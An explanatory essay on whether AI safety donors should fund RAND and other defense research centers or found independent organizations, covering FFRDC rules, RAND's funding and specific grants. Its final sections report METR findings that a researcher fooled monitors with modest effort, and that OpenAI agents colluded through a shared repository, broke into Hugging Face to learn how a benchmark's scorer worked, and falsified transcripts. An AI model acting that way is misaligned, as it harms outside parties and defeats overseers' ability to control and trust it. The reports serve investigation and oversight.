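# Funding Established Defense Research Centers or Building Independent AI Safety Organizations

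## Defense research centers, independent safety groups and who pays for them

Private donors fund a good deal of the research on how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and what governments could do about it. In the United States, donors who want officials to act on that research have two main options. They can fund a nonprofit that already advises the government, such as RAND, which has worked for the Air Force since 1946, or they can fund new organizations created to work on AI risk.

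One grantmaker has backed both established defense research centers and new AI safety organizations. In October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. By September 2026 the grantmaker had been renamed Coefficient Giving, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) called for founders to launch AI safety initiatives on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." Ten million dollars is a small addition to RAND's revenue of several hundred million a year, but it could be a new group's whole budget for years. Pentagon offices already hire RAND, while they have probably never heard of the new group.

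### What an FFRDC is

Much of RAND's standing in Washington comes from a legal category, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A contractor runs an FFRDC under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, called the sponsor, which funds and oversees it. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists but had trouble recruiting them under its own pay and hiring rules. Most of those rules do not bind contractors. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 such centers under 12 agencies, with over $31 billion in federally funded research in fiscal 2024. Most are laboratories, such as Los Alamos and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Ten are "study and analysis centers," which provide advice.

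The basic procurement rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC has more access to government data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor, including access to sensitive information and the proprietary data of the government's suppliers. A center that advises the Air Force on buying aircraft may therefore see figures that aircraft makers keep from each other.

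A center with this access must operate objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), usually cited as Instruction 5000.77, defines such a conflict broadly as any past, present or planned interest that may reduce an organization's ability to give impartial advice or may give it an unfair competitive advantage. The center also may not compete with companies for government work, except for the contract to run an FFRDC. In MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), Julie Bowen, general counsel of the research nonprofit, describes the arrangement as an exchange in which the center gives up conflicts of interest and most chances to bid, and gets the special relationship in return.

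Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements*, the written agreement between sponsor and center lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five more after a review. In practice, these arrangements have been more stable than the terms suggest. Gallo notes that RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and that one Energy Department laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Still, at each review the sponsor has to consider whether it needs the center and whether someone else could do the work.

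The government is now rewriting the whole procurement code. *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a first phase in which model text temporarily replaces each part, and a second phase of formal rulemaking. The new Part 35, published in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, moves the FFRDC rules to sections 35.401 through 35.409 and keeps the provisions on access, duties and the five-year limit.

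Only a federal agency, not a donor, can create one of these centers, and it must first check that no existing source meets the need. Gallo reports that every year since 1993, Congress has used the defense appropriations bill to prohibit the Department of Defense from establishing new FFRDCs. A new AI safety group can hope for Pentagon contracts, but as long as Congress keeps renewing that ban, it cannot gain the status RAND's defense centers hold.

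Of the three relevant nonprofits, RAND mostly produces policy analysis, MITRE is largely an engineering organization, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) does technical and analytical work, mainly for the Pentagon. The table lists their FFRDCs as of February 2026, from Gallo's appendix, with federally funded research spending for fiscal 2024.

| Parent | FFRDC | Sponsor | Spending ($ millions) |
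|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Project Air Force | Defense | 47.8 |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Defense | 37.7 |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | 71.5 |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | 77.6 |
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense | 1,431.7 |
| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | 250.3 |
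| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security Administration | 281.2 |
| MITRE | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | 248.8 |
| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | 163.8 |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.6 |
| IDA | Systems and Analyses Center | Defense | 234.6 |
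| IDA | Center for Communications and Computing | Defense | 85.2 |
| IDA | Science and Technology Policy Institute | National Science Foundation | 12.0 |

RAND's four centers spent about $235 million, the least of the three organizations, compared with $332 million at IDA and $2.4 billion at MITRE. All four are study and analysis centers, so RAND's government work is closer than most of MITRE's to the decision-changing analysis that AI safety donors want to buy. The Arroyo Center serves the Army. The National Defense Research Institute has the widest clientele, which RAND lists as the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy and the Marine Corps.

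### The center and its parent

A donor who gives money to RAND is usually not funding an FFRDC, though people often describe it that way. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor may run an FFRDC as "an identifiable separate operating unit of a parent organization." RAND, MITRE and IDA are parent organizations of this kind. Each may also do work outside its FFRDCs, and donors' money normally pays for that work.

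The procurement rules allow this. The ban on competing for government contracts applies to the FFRDC, and under the Federal Acquisition Regulation a sponsor is "not required" to extend it to the rest of the parent organization. Under the rewritten text, the ban does not apply to the parent's other activities.

The Pentagon's own instruction is more specific. It allows an FFRDC's parent organization to work outside its FFRDC contracts for public bodies and nonprofits, but normally not for companies. Universities that run FFRDCs have more freedom. These rules clearly allow a grant from a charitable foundation. The outside work must not duplicate or compete with the FFRDC's core work, distract from it, or exploit the parent's position as its operator. It must also not damage the center's credibility through an "actual or perceived" conflict of interest.

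That last condition gives sponsors influence over money that never passes through their contracts, and perception alone can trigger it. The department also expects sponsors to review the parent's other work periodically, and it requires conflict-of-interest policies that cover the whole corporation. So although RAND's parts are separate in their accounting and contracts, a gift to one can still cause problems for another.

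RAND's description of its AI work fits the legal picture. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes a group that studies how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, would affect national security. RAND initiates the group's research itself, within its Global and Emerging Risks division, and funds it from operating income and gifts. By RAND's own account, donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. The division's larger AI group is the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), which combines two older centers, one on technology policy and one on biological threats. RAND describes "much" of CAST's research as independently initiated and donor-supported. At least one grant record matches that description. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* covers a $6 million gift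 that Matheny allocated to the older technology policy center, which was never an FFRDC.

According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the National Defense Research Institute belongs to the National Security Research Division, which is separate from CAST's division. A donor to CAST therefore pays for work in one division, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense pays for work in another.

An FFRDC has special access so that it can meet its responsibilities to its sponsor, and nothing in the regulation extends that access to a donor-funded study at the same institution. People can move between the two kinds of work, however. RAND invites researchers from throughout the institution to work with CAST, so an analyst who knows how Air Force planners think may well end up on a donor's project. I would not call that access, because the analyst still needs permission to use restricted data, but such knowledge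 is a large part of what donors hope to find at RAND.

The rules do allow FFRDCs to take some private money. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a "nonsponsor" is any outside organization, governmental or not, that funds specific work at a center. At a defense FFRDC, the sponsor must approve such work in advance, and the work must fit the center's mission. A donor could in principle pay for an AI study inside Project Air Force if the Air Force agreed. RAND's AI centers instead work outside the FFRDCs, which is simpler.

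### Where RAND's money comes from

RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for fiscal 2025 at $469.7 million, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors.

| Source | $ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Department of the Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 72.6 | 15% |
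| Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 4% |
| Contributions | 59.2 | 13% |
| Foundations | 32.2 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 44.1 | 9% |

Federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71 percent, of RAND's revenue. The three defense lines at the top total about $185 million, a little under two-fifths of revenue. ("Secretary of War" is the Secretary of Defense. The department uses both names under a recent executive order.) Health is the second-largest single line, and RAND runs no FFRDC for the health department. The label "defense research center" therefore fits RAND's best-known work but describes the whole institution poorly.

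Contributions and foundations together supplied about $91 million, or 19 percent. That figure covers every subject RAND studies, not just AI safety. RAND's list of grantmakers includes the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation for Parkinson's Research, none of which is an AI safety donor.

RAND names everyone who gave at least $100,000 but doesn't list amounts. It puts the main AI safety donors under "donors" and most of the health and education funders under "grantmakers." If those headings match the revenue lines, most of the AI safety money is in the $59.2 million of contributions, which also includes gifts from State Farm, Liberty Mutual and various individuals. That figure is a rough upper limit at best, because RAND subtracts subcontracts and "RAND-initiated research" from the revenue it reports. Its AI centers mostly initiate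 their own research, so the reported revenue may leave out some of the relevant money.

### The donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of the AI safety donors discussed here. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, which Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, identifies as the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. Coefficient Giving has also been recruiting other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from them in 2025, across all causes.

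Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). The donor expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals may exclude some grants for policy research of the kind RAND does, so they are only a guide to the donor's scale.

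Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives from his own fortune. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and directs their gifts. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at year-end to $266 million by June.

RAND thanks all three, along with Good Ventures and Founders Pledge, for backing its Global and Emerging Risks division. Its wider list of funders separates unrestricted gifts, including those from Longview and Coefficient Giving, from directed ones, including Tallinn's. Coefficient Giving's entry is easy to miss because it appears under the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that distributes money on donors' recommendations.

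Much of this wealth may depend on the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, and not only the donors who work at AI companies, are heavily exposed to AI valuations. The next large source of funding is tied more directly to the industry. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. A fall in AI stocks would hurt both a young safety group and RAND's AI centers, though RAND would still have its government contracts.

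### The independent organizations

An independent safety organization here means one that has its own board, has no government sponsor, and works mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI. It is not accountable to any agency and lacks an FFRDC's special access. Organizations of this kind do quite different jobs.

Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behavior, and sometimes investigate after something has gone wrong. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, is among the best known. Redwood Research, a technical research group, also investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than three times the 2023 gift to RAND, though Redwood is a small fraction of RAND's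 size.

Policy research groups are RAND's closest rivals. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington write reports and brief officials, much as RAND's analysts do, but they cover a narrower range of subjects and, unlike RAND, do not operate FFRDCs.

Advocacy groups campaign for particular laws. Encode, for instance, co-sponsored a California bill on the safety of large AI models in 2024. RAND, by contrast, tells prospective clients that it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes. American tax law limits how much an ordinary charity may lobby, so some groups keep a sister organization that can lobby freely, but donations to it are not tax-deductible.

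The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technically trained fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two, in the hope that some will stay in government. The two routes overlap in training, since RAND has its own graduate school and put part of the 2023 gift into a technology policy training program. They also overlap in evaluation, since CAST and METR jointly run Canary, a project on AI risk evaluation and biosecurity.

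## The case for funding capacity inside RAND and similar institutions

RAND already has most of what a new policy group would spend its first years building. Officials bring it questions. It has a research review process, staff who handle contracts and payroll, and analysts who already hold security clearances for other projects. Republicans and Democrats both know the name. A donor can fund AI researchers there, and supporters of this route expect those researchers to reach more officials, and reach them sooner, than they would at a new organization.

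RAND's client list gives some idea of what a new organization would have to match. Clients that commissioned at least $100,000 of work active in fiscal 2025 include the National Security Agency, Strategic Command (which controls US nuclear forces), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, Britain's technology ministry and the European Commission. RAND therefore already works for several offices that would probably have to respond if an AI system did serious damage. Its list of individual donors also crosses party lines, with both Joyce and Donald Rumsfeld and the family foundation of Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary.

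Government clients mostly pay for answers to questions they already have. By its own account, RAND relies on philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address," and the case for giving to RAND is strongest for that work. An Air Force office with money for a study of aircraft maintenance has little reason to commission one on AI systems that escape human control, though someone there might read such a study if RAND published it. The Pentagon's AI office is already a RAND client, and agencies will presumably buy more AI research as the technology becomes a routine part of their work. Donations therefore do the most good when they fund research that no agency is paying for yet.

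RAND can also answer the suspicion that people who fear AI will pay for research that confirms their fears. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes quality review, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure, and free publication that names the source of funding. The same rules cover RAND's work on health and schools, so RAND did not design them to suit AI donors. A new group could write equally good rules, but it would have no record of following them. Still, this is RAND's description of its own procedures, and it may not reassure an official who distrusts the donors.

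The argument applies beyond RAND and AI. *We should consider funding well-known think tanks to do EA policy research* (DavidZhang, 2022) addressed it to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and has ties to many AI safety donors. The post suggested paying established think tanks to estimate the likelihood of a third world war, for example, or to compare voting systems. It argued that this might often be better than doing the work at institutes close to the movement, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. DavidZhang was a research fellow at a large European think tank, and so had inside knowledge but also a stake in the answer.

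### Two precedents

Open Philanthropy tried this approach on a small scale years before its AI gifts. In May 2014 Vermont's governor signed a bill that required a state report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana but set aside no money for it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* recounts that a state official found $20,000, but Beau Kilmer, who co-directed RAND's drug policy center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. He had approached other foundations without success. Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000.

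The law required a report by January 2015, so nobody had to persuade Vermont to want one. The donor was paying to improve something officials would receive anyway, and RAND was in a position to notice the opportunity and ask. A new organization would rarely hear of such a chance in time.

The second precedent is much larger. Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended at least four of its gifts to RAND. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* begins with the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, whose work included a report by Ash Carter and others on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his coauthors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act. The act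 provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on senators. According to Carter's own account, which Muehlhauser cites in a footnote, Nunn, Lugar and their staffs were already working on a similar plan. As in Vermont, the research reached people who had a use for it. Muehlhauser offers the episode only as an example of technology policy having a large effect, and Carter's group was at Harvard, not at a defense research center. Still, the episode shows that private money can matter a great deal when it pays for experts whom senators will agree to see. We can't tell from it how often that happens, because people retell the successes more than the failures.

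### The gifts and the reasons for them

In one of its AI grants to RAND, Open Philanthropy recommended just $30,751 for Andrew Lohn to explore the state of AI assurance, meaning methods for establishing that a system will work as intended. Muehlhauser later listed a 2020 paper by Lohn among the AI governance work he had found helpful.

The large gifts began in April 2023, less than a year after Matheny became RAND's president. Open Philanthropy explained the first one by saying that Matheny's record had impressed it and that it believed RAND was "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact." That record covered his work at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies; at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, where he was founding director; and in the White House. Muehlhauser names CSET among Open Philanthropy's grantees, so the donor was backing someone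 it already knew.

That sentence is a brief explanation for $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy published a long account of the Vermont grant, which was about a fiftieth of the size, and included a section on risks and reservations. For the AI gifts, it never publicly compared RAND with other possible recipients. A reader has to assemble the full case from RAND's own materials and supporters' more general arguments.

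The table lists the seven large AI gifts.

| Date | $ millions | Terms | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | President's discretion | Technology policy training program; research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | 10.5 | President's discretion | Training program; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | President's discretion | Training program; research fund |
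| July 2024 | 5.0 | President's discretion | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | 6.0 | President's discretion | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | 2.5 | President's discretion | Same four uses as October 2023 |
| September 2025 | 10.0 over three years | For the Canary project | Evaluation methods; tests for dangerous capabilities; sharing of findings |
| Total | 42.0 | | |

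Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* dates one $2.5 million gift to April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* covers the other. Open Philanthropy included the $5 million gift in its grants list and announced the next gift with a date of July 2024. The terms of the Canary gift come from the donor's description, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

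Six of the seven gifts, worth $32 million, let Matheny decide how to spend the money. The last gift, one of the largest, went to a named project. That single gift is weak evidence that the donor changed its policy, especially since the donor had made a discretionary gift four months earlier.

No gift from 2026 seems to be public. RAND's list of funders, updated in October 2026, still includes Coefficient Giving, but the list covers fiscal 2025, and gifts already in the table could explain the entry.

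Open Philanthropy gave RAND a separate $14 million for biosecurity. It again let Matheny decide how to spend the money, and he chose research on pandemic preparedness and the training of biosecurity specialists. This funding has since become harder to separate from the AI funding because CAST works on both subjects. Together, the two bring Open Philanthropy's giving to RAND for catastrophic risks of all kinds to $56 million.

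As a rough check, Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of tax filings, shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024. The AI gifts from those two years total $29.5 million, and the biosecurity gift could account for most or all of the rest. The figures may not match exactly because a foundation may award a gift in one year and pay it in a later one.

Other donors have also judged RAND worth funding, with varying enthusiasm. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel of recommenders advises Jaan Tallinn on grants. In 2025 the fund simulated how the panel would allocate more money than Tallinn was giving. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that RAND would have received $360,000 of an extra $15 million, compared with $290,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent policy group, and $1.21 million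 for METR, a leading evaluator.

The Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors and is housed at the conference organization TED, raised much more. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million goes to METR and the other $21 million or so presumably goes to RAND. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) cites RAND's "more than 75 years of nonpartisan research" as a reason the project would succeed, but it gives just as much space to METR's technical record. It therefore endorses the two together and doesn't show how these donors would have judged RAND alone.

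### From a gift to a research center

RAND used private money to start new work long before AI donors gave it far larger sums. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* notes that a Ford Foundation grant helped RAND become an independent nonprofit in 1948. Much later, RAND combined donations with its own funds to provide $1 million for a new center on racial equity policy.

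Discretionary gifts to RAND are not tied to specific projects, and its president decides how to allocate them. In April 2023, Matheny divided the first between a training program in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers would need on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy reported that after the October gift, he also allocated money to the graduate school and a new center for China studies. RAND now has a China Research Center, directed by Jude Blanchette, in the same division as its AI centers. In August 2024, Matheny assigned an entire gift to the Technology and Security Policy Center.

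This money appeals to a president who is trying to build something because he can hire a good candidate or start a study without first writing a proposal to an agency or a foundation. The donor gives up a say over details in exchange for that speed. The training program and the graduate school also help with the shortage of people who know how both AI systems and Washington work, which money alone can't fix quickly.

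RAND has since built CAST on the work of the technology policy center and its biological counterpart, the Meselson Center. CAST hires full-time and part-time staff in the United States and Europe and draws on students at the graduate school. RAND's *Staff* lists Steph Guerra as director, with separate heads for AI policy, AI security, and biological risk. Henry Willis, the head for biological risk, is also a senior policy researcher and a professor at the school, and a new organization would have to recruit someone like him from outside.

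Nobody outside RAND can calculate how much of CAST the gifts paid for. Open Philanthropy listed Matheny's uses for the money without giving amounts, except for $6 million that went entirely to the Technology and Security Policy Center. The total is probably higher than that, since the research fund and the training program covered the same subject.

### What CAST studies

RAND divides CAST's program into eight areas, some of which concern the physical and technical basis of advanced AI. Researchers on compute, the processing power that AI needs, estimate how much the most advanced systems require and study how governments might use control over it as a policy tool. A related group studies AI's demand for electricity. The AI security group studies how to protect advanced systems, what those systems can do in cyberattacks, and how those capabilities affect strategy.

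The technology policy group develops and criticizes specific legal options, sometimes quickly when a decision-maker needs an answer. Its work is the most traditional think-tank work of the eight, and the closest to what groups like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy do.

Three areas deal mainly with biology. One covers whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon and how to prevent that. Another covers ways to detect outbreaks early and keep essential services running through them. The third concerns "mirror life," a potential form of life built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants. Mirror life does not exist yet, and an agency might not think to study such a danger until a donor had paid for the first work.

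The eighth area is developing AI analysts that can carry out CAST's own research. If that works, it could weaken part of the case for established institutions, because a small group with the same tools could produce far more analysis than a group its size normally would, although the tools could not give it clients or a reputation.

None of the eight headings covers research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A donor who wants technical work on that problem will probably look to Redwood Research or similar groups.

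RAND does not say what share of CAST's research donors support, but Canary must be a large part of that share. RAND's presumed $21 million from the Audacious Project and the $10 million from Open Philanthropy total about $31 million, nearly as much as the six discretionary AI gifts combined. RAND's *Canary* adds that RAND puts some of its own discretionary research funds into related work. Supporters can fairly say that a new organization could not offer this, although some of those funds may also come from private gifts.

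### Why not MITRE or IDA?

Access and reputation may not be all that matters to donors, since no comparable AI safety gift to RAND's peers MITRE or the Institute for Defense Analyses seems to be on public record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of further opportunities had more than 50 entries, including RAND but neither of the other two.

By this argument, IDA has what donors should want. It advertises "unusual access to highly classified and sensitive government and corporate proprietary information," along with strict rules against conflicts of interest. But the sponsors it describes are all government bodies. Its largest center works mainly for the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and another has done research for the National Security Agency for more than 50 years.

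The difference may lie in how much each institution does outside its FFRDCs. RAND's four FFRDCs account for only about half of its revenue. The other half includes health research, education research and a good deal of foundation-funded work, so RAND has staff who know how to deal with donors and programs that can take their money. IDA has less of this. It manages one body that it describes as independent, the Defense Management Institute, but it describes itself mainly in terms of its FFRDCs.

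A donor could try to pay for a study inside one of IDA's FFRDCs. IDA's *What Are FFRDCs?* says outside work qualifies if it needs qualities such as deep expertise, freedom from bias or ready access to sensitive information. Some AI safety research would meet that test, but the donor would still need the sponsor's approval, and an acquisition official has no particular reason to welcome the project.

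A gift of $5 million would be tiny next to MITRE's billions of dollars in FFRDC work, most of it engineering. MITRE also sometimes hires RAND for outside research, and RAND lists MITRE among the organizations that commissioned work in fiscal 2025.

Another, simpler explanation is that Matheny ran RAND, not MITRE or IDA, and Open Philanthropy cited his record as a reason for its gifts. With only one institution as evidence, it is impossible to tell how much of the donor's confidence was in RAND and how much was in him. So far, the case for funding "existing institutions" applies only to RAND under a president the donors trusted.

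### What supporters concede

Open Philanthropy's doubts about the Vermont study also apply to the AI gifts. It found RAND's rates "fairly high." It also noted that a less expensive researcher would have written the report if RAND had not, and that it was hard to know how much more useful RAND's version would be. After publication, Open Philanthropy was generally pleased with the press coverage but had not tried to measure any effect on policy. If the benefit was that hard to judge for one report with a known reader and a deadline, it will be even harder to judge for a research center.

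A deeper worry is that good research might push policy in the wrong direction. For some goals, nobody knows whether achieving them would make the world safer or more dangerous, a problem Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty." Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, but they might also shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He illustrates expected benefit with a $1 million grant that has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of that 40 percent were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit would be zero.

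RAND's standing does not reduce this problem and may make it worse, since officials are more likely to act on bad advice from an adviser they trust. Muehlhauser responds by favoring research that helps establish which goals are worth pursuing and by avoiding many goals whose effects are too unclear. He also accepts that most of the money may achieve little. Open Philanthropy practiced what it called "hits-based giving," in which a few great successes are supposed to justify many failures, and he acknowledges that the organization might never fund anything in AI governance as valuable as the work behind Nunn-Lugar.

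Muehlhauser thought that relatively few AI governance researchers shared his focus on AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He was willing to fund researchers without that focus, as long as their work had a decent chance of helping. An institution as broad as RAND will employ many of them. They may be excellent analysts of export controls or pandemic detection but still return to other subjects when the grant runs out.

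## The case for founding independent AI safety organizations

Supporters of new organizations argue that a group founded to reduce AI risk can hire and choose projects for that purpose alone, with no other clients who might object. When an AI grant to RAND runs out, the researchers it paid for can move to other subjects, while staff at the evaluator METR have no other subject.

Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, explained in a fundraising appeal why it has to compete with what AI companies pay. Part of METR's job is to check the companies' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models. Checking them takes people who could otherwise work at the companies. RAND could also raise salaries for a few AI specialists, but it would presumably have to justify that to the rest of its staff.

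New groups are also freer to campaign for policies. RAND promises to publish freely, so it could publish an analyst's conclusion that Congress should ban some use of AI that the Pentagon favors. But it would be very unlikely to spend the next year campaigning for the ban, because it could lose federal clients. An independent group has no federal clients to lose, but it could lose donors, and it often has only a few.

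Coefficient Giving's call for founders rests on the related idea that some problems do not belong to any existing institution. Donors may soon have a more practical reason to want new groups. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to Stan. One percent of that would nearly equal RAND's annual revenue. RAND could not absorb much of the new money and still work mainly for the government.

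### What the law allows

Many of these groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts. The charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, but they may lobby, which means urging legislators to pass or reject particular bills, as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what they do. Because that phrase is vague, a charity can choose a fixed limit instead, under section 501(h). The limit is 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spent $8.2 million, as METR did in 2024, could spend about $560,000 of it on lobbying.

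Most policy research doesn't count toward the limit on lobbying. A charity can publish a study that favors a bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge readers to contact legislators. It can also give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing. A think tank can therefore influence a bill a good deal without lobbying.

A social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without limit and may do some campaigning, as long as that is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it as charity, and many foundations will not or cannot fund it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Public First Action both have this form. Public First Action has ties to three political action committees, one supporting Republicans, one Democrats and one bipartisan. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action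 says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic gave it $20 million, so a group can be independent of the government and still take money from a company it wants the government to regulate.

RAND and METR are both 501(c)(3)s, so the tax code gives them the same room to lobby. RAND's government contracts are a bigger obstacle. The government does not reimburse contractors for lobbying Congress, so RAND would have to use other money, and the agencies that hire it may have their own positions on the bills. A 501(c)(4) must choose between lobbying and receiving federal grants or loans, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act prohibits doing both.

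### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) dates its founding to 2023. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of tax filings, shows 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7 percent of it from contributions, and expenses of $8.2 million. METR's website now lists 32 technical and operations staff, in addition to leaders and policy staff.

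METR's donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes once said METR was open to gifts from ordinary employees of those companies, within limits, but it now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company.

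Despite these rules, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models and some nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

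METR got a closer look at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software repository and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

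Early coverage by The Decoder, based on OpenAI's own report, described agents that broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR came to a different view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. (As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.)

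The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking up the answers would not have stopped agents that could already produce them. More seriously, the agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts, which investigators rely on to find out what happened. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, did this work over six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to fill gaps the researchers had pointed out. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. That was far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and warned that those agents were often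 unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free model access.

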